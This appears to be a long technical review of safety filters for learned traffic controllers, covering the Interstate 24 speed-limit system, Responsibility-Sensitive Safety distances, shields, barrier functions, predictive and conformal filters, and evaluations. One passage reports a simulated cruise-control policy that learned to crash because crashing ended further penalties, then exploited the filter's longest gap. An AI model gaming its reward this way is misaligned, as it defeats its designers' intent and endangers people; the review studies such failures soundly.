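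Chance is another possible explanation. Over a year, the first row amounts to about 221 crashes before and 190 after. If crashes happened independently at a constant rate, a difference at least that large would arise about one time in eight. The halving of secondary crashes, from about 86 to 43, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Even a real reduction would not show what the learned policy contributed, because that policy controlled the signs for only the last three and a half months of the second year and the rule-based algorithm ran for the rest. Variable limits can also reduce crashes without a learned policy. Zhang and colleagues cite an 18% drop in injury crashes after a Belgian system was introduced, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports a 22% lower rate of fatal and injury crashes in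 Virginia.

### Later evaluations

Castro and Barbour (2025), in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, correctly repeat the 14% figure as a fall in crashes when the limits were active. *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), the U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of their report, omits that qualification from its headline, which states that the system led to 14% fewer crashes on the corridor.

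Castro and Barbour compared January 2021 to June 2023 with June 2023 to December 2024. Primary crashes fell by 7%, rear-end collisions by 10% and fatal collisions by 11%, while traffic grew by 8%. The later period includes more months under the learned policy but still mixes the two algorithms. The evaluation was also not fully independent, because the consultancy Stantec led both the project's management and its evaluation.

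Gu and Han, at the University of Tennessee, had no stated part in developing the system, although the state transport department paid for their study. They found 14.0% fewer rear-end crashes and 13.8% fewer secondary crashes after the signs went live. The fall in rear-end crashes supports the idea that earlier warnings help. But the fall in secondary crashes is far smaller than the 50% that Zhang and colleagues reported. Different crash databases may account for some of the difference, because Gu and Han found that Tennessee keeps crash records in several databases that nobody has fully reconciled.

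Other changes to the corridor make it hard to isolate the effect of the speed-limit signs. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) lists signal upgrades, emergency pull-offs, longer ramps and lane-control signs among these changes. Gu and Han measured a 19.2% rise in average speed near one lengthened ramp.

The two evaluations disagree most about the system's benefit per dollar spent, which Castro and Barbour estimate at $4.98 and Gu and Han at $1.13. Castro and Barbour count about $30.4 million a year in savings from fewer crashes and shorter delays. Gu and Han put the crash savings at $10.1 million a year and describe the travel-time savings as modest, so much of the gap seems to come from different estimates of the savings from shorter delays.

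Gu and Han also found that peak congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer, probably because the system lowers limits early and cautiously. In the simulations, too, both algorithms lengthened queues compared with a fixed limit. But traffic also grew, by 10.3% westbound and 3% eastbound, which alone would lengthen the peak. Average travel times rose in the first year of the signs and fell in the second, when the learned policy was in control. Gu and Han attribute the improvement to drivers getting used to the signs, and warn that it may not last if drivers learn that nobody enforces the limits.

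To isolate the effect of the learned policy, the traffic centre could alternate the two algorithms week by week, as the operators of *Traffic-R1* alternated that system with manual control, and count crashes under each. With about 42 crashes a month, a 10% difference would take years to detect, so warnings and response times are more practical measures. Outside researchers would also need the operating data, much of which consultants and contractors hold. Gu and Han found that this made the data hard to obtain for an impartial evaluation.

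## Filters that predict what an action will lead to

The guards on Interstate 24 compare each speed limit with neighbouring limits and current readings, but they do not forecast what drivers will do next. A filter that enforces a state constraint such as "no collision" must forecast, because an acceleration rarely breaks the constraint at the moment the policy chooses it. Any crash would come seconds later, depending on what the driver ahead does and how well the brakes work.

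### Safe sets

The filter must prevent collisions in the next moment and also keep the car out of states where braking can no longer prevent a later one. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h), ten metres behind a stationary lorry, has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

A safe set is a set of collision-free states with one further property: in each of them, some backup action keeps the vehicle inside the set, whatever the traffic does within the limits of the model. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write Ω* for the largest such set. They prove that from any state outside it, every fixed policy has some chance of eventually failing. The safe actions in a state s are then

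A_safe(s) = { a : every state that can follow a lies in Ω* }

Unlike the permitted phases at a traffic light, this set depends on what other people do next.

For example, two cars are travelling in one lane at 30 m/s. The rear car can always brake at 4 m/s², and the lead car never brakes harder than 8 m/s². Stopping from speed v at a braking rate b takes v²/(2b) metres, so the rear car needs 112.5 metres and the lead car needs at least 56.25 metres. If the gap is at least the difference between these distances, which is also 56.25 metres, the rear car can avoid hitting the lead car by braking at once. Those gaps are in the safe set, and braking at 4 m/s² is the backup action.

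The limit of 8 is essential because the safe set on a busy motorway would be empty if the model allowed other drivers to do anything physically possible. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, point out that a car surrounded by others on a wide motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. They therefore assume only that other drivers behave in a "reasonable" way, based on the legal duty of care. They aim for a car that never causes a crash, which is a weaker goal than a car that is never in one.

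### The safe following distance

Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, also allows for the time a car takes to react. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the response time. During that time the rear car may still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B.

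Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s before it brakes, then takes another 120.1 metres to stop. The lead car stops in 56.25 metres. The safe distance is how much farther the rear car travels than the lead car, about 79 metres.

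The proof that this distance prevents rear-end collisions is by induction over time. The car starts at a safe distance. If the distance becomes unsafe, the car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula allows for the worst case during this response, so the response ends without a collision and in a safe state, from which the same argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following one another under the rule do not collide. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the relationship between the model's requirements as assume–guarantee, meaning that the guarantee holds as long as the assumptions do.

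The filter can fail in unfamiliar traffic when the formula's assumptions no longer hold. For other conditions, the table gives the distance the formula would require and the worst-case impact speed if the car still keeps only 79 metres.

| Conditions | Safe distance | Impact speed from 79 m |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 79 m | None |
| Lead car brakes at 9 | 85 m | 7 m/s (25 km/h) |
| Own braking falls to 2 | 199 m | 22 m/s (79 km/h) |
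| Own braking 2, lead braking 4 | 143 m | 16 m/s (58 km/h) |

In the lower rows, the proof is still valid, but the cars on the road don't brake as it assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than B, the induction fails and there may be an accident. They suggest different parameters for wet or icy roads, which requires a person or system to detect those conditions. The last row is the more likely icy case, since ice usually affects both cars, and even then the safe distance nearly doubles.

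*Slow Down, Move Over* uses the proof to derive monitors that check whether simulated cars move according to the model. On a road, such a monitor could detect a lead car braking at 9, but only after the braking had begun, when the gap was already too short.

Assuming the worst from the start would mean setting B to infinity. The last term would then vanish, and the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which requires a gap of 135 metres. Even with 79-metre gaps, a lane of five-metre cars travelling at 30 m/s would carry only about 1,280 vehicles an hour, while the Interstate 24 training simulation fed 1,850 into each lane. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into a long gap. If one does so 40 metres ahead and then brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind can't stop in time, although it was not at fault.

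Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues favor proof over road testing because testing would take too much driving. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. Confirming a rate a thousand times lower would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and the test would have to be repeated after every software change. This is a good reason to prove whatever one can, but the braking limits are factual claims that no proof can establish. Showing that lead cars brake harder than 8 m/s² less than once in a billion hours would take a similar amount of data. The researchers want regulators to set the limits, which would settle who is to blame for a crash but wouldn't change how hard cars can brake.

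### A shield

The three main filters use safe sets in different ways. A shield works from a finite list of states and actions. To build one, an engineer divides gaps and speeds into cells and starts with every cell that contains no collision. She then deletes each cell from which every action might lead to a collision or a deleted cell, and repeats this until there are no more cells to delete. The remaining cells form the safe set, and at runtime the shield blocks any action that might lead out of it.

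For the two cars at 30 m/s, with a decision every half-second, the shield can be worked out by hand. The shield allows an action if the car could still avoid a collision afterwards by braking at 4 m/s², even if the lead car immediately starts braking at 8 m/s².

| Action for the next half-second | Smallest gap at which the shield allows it |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 | 79.1 m |
| Hold speed | 71.3 m |
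| Brake at 2 | 63.6 m |
| Brake at 4 | 56.3 m |

The first row gives the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance, because that formula assumes acceleration throughout the response time. A shield that checks each action separately is less restrictive. At 75 metres, it forbids accelerating but lets the policy maintain the current speed.

### A control barrier function

A shield does nothing until an action would leave the safe set, and it may then require hard braking. A control barrier function makes the correction gradual. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside, and the filter requires

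dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero it must fall ever more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so the state never leaves the set.

In the example, h can be the number of metres by which the gap exceeds the minimum for immediate braking:

h = gap − v_r²/8 + v_f²/16

Suppose that the lead car brakes at 8. Its remaining forward motion lengthens the gap by v_f metres a second, and its loss of speed reduces the last term by the same amount, so the two cancel. If the rear car accelerates at u, h changes at the rate −v_r(1 + u/4), and the requirement becomes

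u ≤ 4(αh/v_r − 1)

The filter then solves a small optimisation to find the u closest to the policy's proposal, by squared difference, that satisfies this inequality. With α = 1 per second and both cars at 30 m/s, the limits are as follows.

| Gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 101.25 m | 45 m | 2 m/s² |
| 86.25 m | 30 m | 0 |
| 71.25 m | 15 m | −2 m/s² |
| 56.25 m | 0 | −4 m/s² |

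If the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 when the gap is 71.25 metres, the filter makes the car brake at 2 instead. When there are other constraints, such as one for a second vehicle merging from a ramp, the optimisation searches for the action closest to the policy's output that satisfies all of them.

This h never requires more braking than the car can deliver, because the strictest limit inside the safe set is −4, but some barrier functions do. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) lists the lack of any guarantee about input limits among the method's weaknesses. Under a plain two-second rule, h = gap − 2v_r, a car at 30 m/s with a 65-metre gap has h = 5. If the lead car has slowed to 15 m/s, the inequality requires braking at 5, which a car limited to 4 can't do. The states that satisfy the two-second rule don't form a safe set for this car.

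A wrong braking limit also causes an error in h. If the lead car brakes at 9 m/s², h at first falls 3.75 metres a second faster than the filter expects. By the time the lead car has stopped, the total error is 6.25 metres, which is the difference between the safe distances of 79 and 85 metres.

### A predictive filter

A predictive filter needs no formula for the whole safe set. At each step it looks for one complete escape plan that begins with the proposed action or something close to it. In the version that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe, the filter chooses a sequence of H actions, u₀ to u_{H−1}, that differs as little as possible from what the policy would do, subject to four conditions:

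1. The plan starts from the current state.
2. For each later step, the filter calculates every state the system could be in, given a nominal model plus any error w from a bounded set W. All of those states must satisfy the constraints.
3. Every action is within the limits of the actuators.
4. The plan ends in a small set of states that a known backup controller can hold indefinitely, such as standing still.

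The filter carries out only the first action of its plan and then solves the problem again. If it finds a plan at one step, it will find one at the next, because the rest of the old plan, followed by the backup controller, still works.

The plan has to be long enough to reach the final set. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 30 m/s takes 7.5 seconds to stop, or 75 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the filter must finish its calculation within each step. The filter also has to allow for errors. If the car's real braking could be up to 0.5 m/s² below the nominal 4 m/s², the stopping distance could rise from 112.5 to 128.6 metres, so the filter has to keep a margin of about 16 metres.

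The guarantee now depends on W, the bound on the model's prediction error. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested their filter on a small drone and set the bound to the largest difference they measured between predicted and actual states. This ties the guarantee to the conditions of the experiment. A bound measured on dry roads may not hold on icy ones, where the policy is also least reliable. One response is to adjust the margins while the filter is in service.

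### Whether filtering costs performance

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter need not worsen a controller's performance to make it safer, although engineers often assume that filters do. They call a filter perfect if, in every state of Ω*, it always outputs a safe action and leaves the policy's proposed action unchanged when that action is already safe.

They then treat the filter as part of the environment. The policy proposes a, the filter turns it into φ(s, a), and the world responds to φ(s, a). Their theorem makes three claims about training in this filtered environment:

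- The system stays in Ω* throughout training, however bad the policy is.
- A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of the standard kind also converges in the filtered one.
- A policy whose value is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment is, when it runs through the same filter, within ε of the best policy that never violates the constraint.

The third claim follows from the Q-value formula, which takes the highest value over the available actions. The filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged, so the maximum over all proposals equals the maximum over the safe actions. At a gap of 75 metres, for instance, the filter might change "accelerate" to "hold speed", but holding speed was already an option, so the best available result is the same. The two problems therefore have the same equation for the optimal value,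 and because that equation has only one solution, their optimal values are equal.

The theorem assumes that Ω* contains at least one state, that training starts inside it, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect filter exists. It also assumes that the transition probabilities and the rewards stay the same over time. Oh and colleagues say that engineers need to compute the filter only once, provided that the transition probabilities and the forbidden states do not change. But the transition probabilities do change when demand or drivers' behaviour shifts. The theorem compares two policies in the same environment and does not cover a policy that moves to a different one.

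If the filter's model is too cautious, the filter blocks safe actions, as when a cruise controller requires 199 metres on a dry road. The system stays safe, but the filter doesn't meet the second condition for a perfect filter, and the policy may lose performance. If the model is too optimistic, the filter lets the system leave Ω*, after which no policy can rule out a failure. The same filter can make both mistakes in one day if its braking limit is set for damp roads and the weather alternates between sun and ice.

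The convergence claim also covers only algorithms that already have a convergence guarantee, under conditions such as sufficient exploration. For those algorithms, the guarantee carries over to the filtered environment. Neural-network training often has no such guarantee, and some of the Lemgo policies trained with a correcting filter got stuck.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In one task the robot drove to a goal between pillars, and in the other it circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. They ran each method five times with two filters, both built on a learned backup policy. The first filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. The second simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy,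 and allowed the action only if the robot stopped safely. No violations occurred with this filter. Policies trained with either filter scored at least as well as the unfiltered ones.

These results support the claim that a good filter need not hurt performance. They don't show how a filter performs when its model is wrong, because the robot stayed in the simulated conditions the researchers had built the filter for.

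### Overrides that cause oscillation

The main practical objection to filters is that they can work against the policy. The policy repeatedly pushes the system towards the edge of the safe set and the filter pushes it back, which control engineers call chattering.

In a simple case, the lead car holds a steady 30 m/s, and the policy driving the car behind it always asks to accelerate at 2 m/s². Every half-second, a filter compares the gap with the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance and brakes at 4 m/s² if the gap is too short.

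| Time | Speed | Gap | Safe distance | What the car does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 29 m/s | 80.25 m | 71.0 m | Accelerates at 2 |
| 0.5 s | 30 m/s | 80.50 m | 79.1 m | Accelerates at 2 |
| 1.0 s | 31 m/s | 80.25 m | 87.5 m | Filter brakes at 4 |
| 1.5 s | 29 m/s | 80.25 m | 71.0 m | Accelerates at 2 |

The last row repeats the first, so the cycle never ends. The filter overrides one decision in three and no collision occurs, but the passengers feel the brakes every 1.5 seconds and the drivers behind have to react each time. With the same policy, the barrier function avoids this by easing the car to a steady 30 m/s at a gap of 86.25 metres, about six metres longer.

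Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead recommend training the policy with the filter in place. They suggest three changes: the filter corrects the policy's actions during training as well as in service, the policy loses reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction, and every training run starts from a state in which the filter can find a safe plan. They report that, in simulation and on the real drone, these changes reduced chattering, eliminated violations during training and improved final performance. A policy trained without the filter tracked its intended flight path poorly once the filter began to intervene.

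This is consistent with the theorem, which also requires training with the filter. The disagreement is about whether the policy needs any further signal that the filter exists. Oh and colleagues prove that it doesn't, if training reaches the optimum. But the optimum depends on the reward, so if nothing in the reward discourages hard braking, the cycle in the table may be optimal, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. A penalty on the filter's corrections is an easy safeguard to add when nobody is sure that the reward accounts for comfort or the traffic behind.

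Neither remedy is fully reliable when conditions change. A policy adapts to the filter in the states it meets during training, but unfamiliar traffic can bring it to the edge of the safe set in states it did not train on. If an operator changes the filter's parameters for winter, the policy no longer runs with the filter it trained with, and the theorem's conclusion about performance no longer applies.

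### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest road test of learned cruise control took place on the same motorway as the speed-limit system, in the week of 14 November 2022. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the policy, which was meant to smooth stop-and-go waves by leaving room ahead and avoiding sharp changes of speed.

The first policy set the car's acceleration directly, but a filter could override it. The filter predicted whether the car would reach the vehicle ahead within six seconds, deliberately overestimating the car's own speed, and if so braked at 3 m/s². It made the car accelerate if the gap exceeded 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever was longer. With both cars at 30 m/s, the policy could choose the acceleration at any gap between 30 and 180 metres.

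The 30 metres is far less than the 79 in the earlier example because this filter assumes the lead car will keep its current speed rather than brake. From a 30-metre gap, braking at 3 m/s² without delay prevents a collision only if the lead car brakes at 3.75 m/s² or less. Jang and colleagues describe the filter as a soft constraint that served mainly to improve training, and note that cars on the road have many other failsafes.

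The development history also shows how a policy can exploit its surroundings. In the first version, simulated cars crashed because crashing prevented further penalties. Crashes continued in the second version, even though the policy now lost reward whenever the gap went outside the filter's limits. They stopped in the third version, which also counted the fuel used by the 24 cars behind and looked further ahead. But that policy kept the longest gap the filter allowed, so the researchers added a penalty for long gaps.

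For the road test, the team switched to a policy that adjusted the cruise control already fitted to 100 Nissan Rogues. This let them use many more cars, and it meant that the manufacturer's system remained responsible for keeping a distance. Three layers separated the policy from a collision:

1. **Clipping.** The policy chose a speed setting and one of three gap settings. The software limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and then to between 20 and 73 mph. At 50 mph, for example, a request for 30 became 35.
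2. **The car's own cruise control.** It measured the distance to the vehicle ahead and decided how much to accelerate or brake.
3. **The driver.** A trained driver sat in every car, steered it and could brake.

The policy's input showed whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres ahead but not how far away it was, so the policy could not have kept a safe distance by itself. The three gap settings correspond to about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds, or 36, 45 and 60 metres at 30 m/s, all less than 79 metres. By the same formula, a 60-metre gap is safe only if the car is certain to brake at about 4.8 m/s² or more, and the 36-metre gap requires 6.2 m/s². The policy's training has no bearing on whether the Rogue's cruise control or driver would have braked that hard.

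Jang and colleagues' results do not show how often clipping changed the policy's setting. An override rate would be hard to define for the cruise control, because it converted every setting into an acceleration and so never passed the policy's action through unchanged.

The faults the team recorded during the week came from the inputs and the software. On Monday, when only five cars ran the policy, the speed setting jumped to 59 mph whenever a car came to a complete stop. The team added new clipping logic the next day. The published formula reduces a request for 59 mph at a standstill to 20 mph, and the cruise control would still hold the car behind a stationary vehicle. On Wednesday, some eastbound cars registered as westbound, the direction in which the policy was supposed to be active. The server that supplied target speeds was also offline for about ten minutes that day, and on Thursday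 it responded slowly or not at all. The policy ran on 100 cars on Friday, after a fix.

The effect on traffic is uncertain because nobody knows what traffic would have been like that week without the test cars. Jang and colleagues used the I-24 MOTION cameras to compare vehicles at different distances behind the nearest active test car. Close behind a test car, speeds varied less and vehicles burned less fuel. For slower traffic on Friday morning, they measured the spread of speeds and accelerations by the determinant of the covariance matrix. It was 10.23 within 300 metres of a test car and 14.40 between 300 and 600 metres.

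This fits a smoothing effect, but there are other explanations. Vehicles stand closer together in dense traffic, so observations made just behind a test car may come disproportionately from congestion, where speeds are lower anyway. Average speed was lower just behind the test cars. The fuel figures appear to be rates per unit of time, and a slower car can burn less fuel per second without burning less per mile. Jang and colleagues also compared Friday with Tuesday, when bad weather kept the main fleet off the road, but the weather alone could explain that difference.

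The simulations allow a cleaner comparison because the same traffic can run with and without the policy. In one congested case based on recorded driving, using the policy in 4% of the vehicles improved fuel economy by 9.1%. But in free-flowing traffic, the policy designed for congestion reduced average speed by at least 27%, so the researchers trained a second policy for higher speeds and switched between the two at 60 mph.

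## Filters that adjust their margins, and tests under changed conditions

A predictive filter's margin may be too narrow once conditions change, so some newer filters calculate it statistically from recorded errors, and some of these keep revising it while the car is driving.

### From recorded errors to a margin

Conformal prediction works with any predictor, even a poor one. For example, a cruise-control filter might predict the gap to the car ahead one step in advance.

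1. The engineer runs the predictor on 99 steps that she did not use to build it and records how many metres each prediction was off by.
2. She sorts the errors by size and, for 95% coverage, takes the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8 metres.
3. The filter then treats every predicted gap as if it might be 0.8 metres too long, and allows only actions that would still be safe with the shorter gap.

Suppose the 95th smallest of 99 recorded errors is 0.8 metres. The next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th in size, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than 0.8 metres. With n recorded errors and an allowed miss rate α, the engineer sets the margin to the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. If that rank is higher than n, there are too few recorded errors and the margin is infinite.

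A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 predictions a minute, so 95% coverage still allows about 30 misses a minute. A miss may not lead to a collision, because the car may have room to spare. But coverage is an average over all situations. If lead cars brake hard in 3% of steps, the filter could miss at all of those steps and still exceed 95% coverage. Reducing the expected misses to one an hour would require a miss rate of one in 36,000, and therefore at least 35,999 recorded errors.

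### Why a change in traffic breaks the guarantee

The calculation assumes that the 100 errors are exchangeable, meaning they are equally likely to have occurred in any order. If the 99 recorded errors come from light traffic and the 100th comes from a crowded evening, the 100th is more likely to be the largest. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues write in *When Environments Shift* (2026) that the guarantees "collapse" after such a shift.

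Exchangeability can also fail without any outside change. Successive states of one drive depend on each other, so their order matters. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that the controller can also cause a shift, because others react differently when its policy changes. For instance, a wider margin might lead more drivers to cut in, and the recorded errors would then be out of date.

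A limit on the size of the shift preserves part of the guarantee. If the shift moves at most a share ε of the probability between outcomes, coverage falls by at most ε. With ε = 0.1, coverage could fall from 95% to 85%, which would mean 90 misses a minute. The engineer can compensate by choosing a margin of higher rank in the record, but once ε reaches 0.05, this bound alone cannot guarantee 95% coverage for any finite margin from the record.

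Rahaman and colleagues measure an indicator of changed conditions, such as traffic density. A generative model produces artificial trajectories for the measured conditions, and their planner uses these to calculate the margin, with an allowance for the model's errors. They report good coverage in simulation under several shifts. The approach depends on measuring a quantity that reflects the change. Traffic density, for example, would not show that the road had frozen.

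### Margins that adapt while the system runs

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the exchangeability assumption and accepted a weaker guarantee. Their method replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working rate that changes after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is a step size. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.00475, which widens the margin. A step without a miss raises the rate by 0.00025.

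Over T steps, the actual miss rate differs from α by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(Tλ), however the traffic behaves. If the working rate α₁ starts at 0.05, this limit is 191/T. At ten steps a second, the limit is 32 percentage points after one minute and falls to one percentage point after about 32 minutes.

The guarantee gives little assurance in any particular emergency. Over 36 seconds without a miss, the working rate rises from 0.05 to 0.14. If the lead car then brakes harder than in any recorded step, the filter can miss 30 times in a row before the working rate falls below zero and the margin becomes infinite. Those 30 steps last three seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 90 metres.

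Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-price volatility. It kept its coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed version failed to do so for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. But they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, about two years, and a driver needs protection over much shorter periods.

Later versions respond faster. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) corrects old errors as new data arrive, but still guarantees coverage only as a long-run average. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds coverage over shorter periods, with the added assumption that coverage changes smoothly with the working rate.

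*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter built on this rule. A neural network estimates how safe the policy's action is, and the filter switches to a learned backup policy when that estimate minus the adaptive margin is too low, as it always is when the margin is infinite. The filter limits how often the network overestimates safety by more than the margin, which Huriot and colleagues call a soft guarantee. This is not a limit on how often collisions happen. In two simulated navigation tasks, they found fewer safety violations than with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

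### Frozen cruise-control policies in heavier cars

A fixed margin is a fair comparison only if it is well chosen. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) included tuned fixed margins in their simulated tests of adaptive cruise control. They used 12 frozen controllers: eight trained by reinforcement learning, three trained by imitation, and one standard car-following formula.

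The simulations covered four conditions: a 1,500 kg car on a flat road, an 1,800 kg car on a flat road, a 1,500 kg car on a three-degree slope, and an 1,800 kg car on the same slope with a weaker response to commands. In one scenario the lead car braked once at 4 m/s², and in the other it stopped and drove off again. Each run lasted up to 50 seconds and counted as safe if the car never collided and always kept a gap of at least three metres plus the distance it travels in 1.5 seconds.

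The filter's predictor assumes that the lead car holds its speed. Zhou and colleagues recorded 500 one-step prediction errors in ordinary conditions with random cruising actions, and obtained a margin of 0.092 for 90% coverage. Each error counts a metre of gap, a metre per second of speed and a degree of slope equally. The filter permits an action only if a list of vehicle models predicts a safe next state with this margin to spare, and it picks the permitted action closest to the policy's. If no action is permitted, it brakes as hard as it can. The adaptive version recalculates the margin every ten steps from the last 100 errors, but never sets it below 0.092. It also drops the vehicle models that fit worst.

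Coverage implies a safe next state only under three conditions:

1. The recorded errors must be independent draws from one distribution, and errors in service must differ from it by no more than a known ε.
2. The margin must be at least 1.8 times the calibrated error, or 0.166. An error in speed also changes the gap the car needs, so the safety measure can be off by more than the prediction.
3. The action the car finally carries out, including emergency braking, must satisfy the constraint under the same predictor that produced the recorded errors.

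The chance of a safe next step is then at least 1 − α − ε. Zhou and colleagues did not estimate ε, and their standard filter uses the smaller margin of 0.092. They also tested a version with the larger margin and the matching predictor. It used emergency braking on 1,224 of 90,000 steps, and on 812 of these even full braking could not satisfy the constraint, so the third condition failed in practice. This version kept 149 of 180 runs safe.

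The main comparison covered 2,400 runs per method.

| Method | Safe runs | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41.7% | – |
| Barrier function, one vehicle model | 74.4% | 8.11% |
| Fixed margin of 0.092 | 88.9% | 6.51% |
| Gibbs and Candès' adaptive rule | 89.0% | 6.57% |
| Zhou and colleagues' adaptive margin | 94.3% | 6.63% |
| Fixed margin of 0.45 | 95.3% | 6.77% |
| Barrier function, eight vehicle models | 99.0% | 8.02% |

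Without a filter, 904 runs ended in a collision. No run with a filter did, so the remaining failures were gaps that became too short.

The adaptive margin did better than the calibrated fixed margin, but a larger fixed margin did slightly better than both. In a separate test, a fixed margin chosen on development runs kept 162 of 180 runs safe and the adaptive filter kept 158 safe, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither result is a reason to prefer an adaptive margin when an engineer can tune a fixed one on representative data.

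The barrier function with eight vehicle models performed best, although it did not learn from errors. Its models covered every combination of two weights, two slopes and two response strengths, including every vehicle condition in the test. The result shows that anticipating the right changes helps, but it might not hold for changes the models do not cover.

Making the simulated car heavier also caused failures. With the fixed margin of 0.45, 98.0% of stop-and-go runs were safe at the normal weight, but only 82.3% were safe with the heavier car. On the slope, all runs were safe, probably because the hill helped the car slow down.

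High coverage at each step did not prevent these failures. The margin of 0.092 covered 97.0% of errors in a one-step check. In a separate sensitivity test of 120 runs with the same margin, every run contained at least one error that exceeded it, and only 79.2% of runs were safe. Nearly all of these larger errors occurred while the lead car was changing speed. When it braked at 4 m/s², its speed fell by 0.4 m/s in one step, so a predictor that assumed constant speed was wrong by about 0.4, more than four times the margin.

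The filter's results also depended on when the braking happened. In another set of 120 runs, the adaptive filter kept every run safe for the first ten seconds, but kept 87.5% safe over 50 seconds.

Another approach is to calibrate on the largest error in each run, which gives margins of about 0.40 to 0.41. A filter with margins set this way kept 170 of 180 runs safe, as many as the best barrier function in the same test. But the calibration runs came from the same changed conditions as the test. Changing the margin also changes how the car drives, so the guarantee would require another round of calibration.

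### A safety budget divided among the steps

A conformal margin responds to the predictor's errors. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, instead starts from a limit on the total risk during a drive. His Constraint Projection Safety Shield gives each action a cost, based in most tasks on how close the car comes to other vehicles. If the budget for T steps is B and the car has spent C by step t, the basic limit on the next action is

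(B − C) / (T − t)

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The filter then multiplies the limit by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks when traffic is dense or its density is changing quickly. If the policy's action costs more than the result, the filter substitutes a cheaper one.

With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit for the first step is 0.1. If another driver cuts in and that step uses 5 of the budget, the limit falls to about 0.05. If the first 90 steps use none of it, the limit rises to 1.0, even though the last ten steps may be just as dangerous as the first ten.

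Tomashevskiy says the filter becomes stricter as the car uses up its budget. Under the formula, however, the basic limit never falls as long as every step stays within it, because each step then leaves at least as much of the budget for each remaining step. The limit falls only after a step exceeds it, either because no available action would have stayed within it or because the filter misjudged the action's cost. Until then, only the traffic factor can make the filter stricter.

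If the cost estimates are correct and there is always an action that fits within the remaining budget, the total cost stays within the budget. But the budget limits closeness to other vehicles, so it does not directly bound the number of collisions.

The tests used four simulated driving tasks: merging, motorway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack. Some runs kept traffic conditions constant, and others varied traffic density and behaviour by three different degrees. The tests ran the same trained policy with and without the filter. The table gives average collision rates, calculated from the results for each of the four tasks.

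| Conditions | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.0750 | 0.0015 |
| Mild change | 0.0745 | 0.0035 |
| Average change | 0.0976 | 0.0126 |
| High change | 0.0816 | 0.0100 |
| All conditions | 0.0822 | 0.0069 |

The filter cut the collision rate by 98% in stationary conditions and by 90% in changing ones. With the filter, the rate in changing conditions was 0.0087, nearly six times the rate in stationary ones. If these rates count collisions per simulated drive, the overall rate of 0.0069 means about seven collisions per thousand drives, which would be unacceptable on a road.

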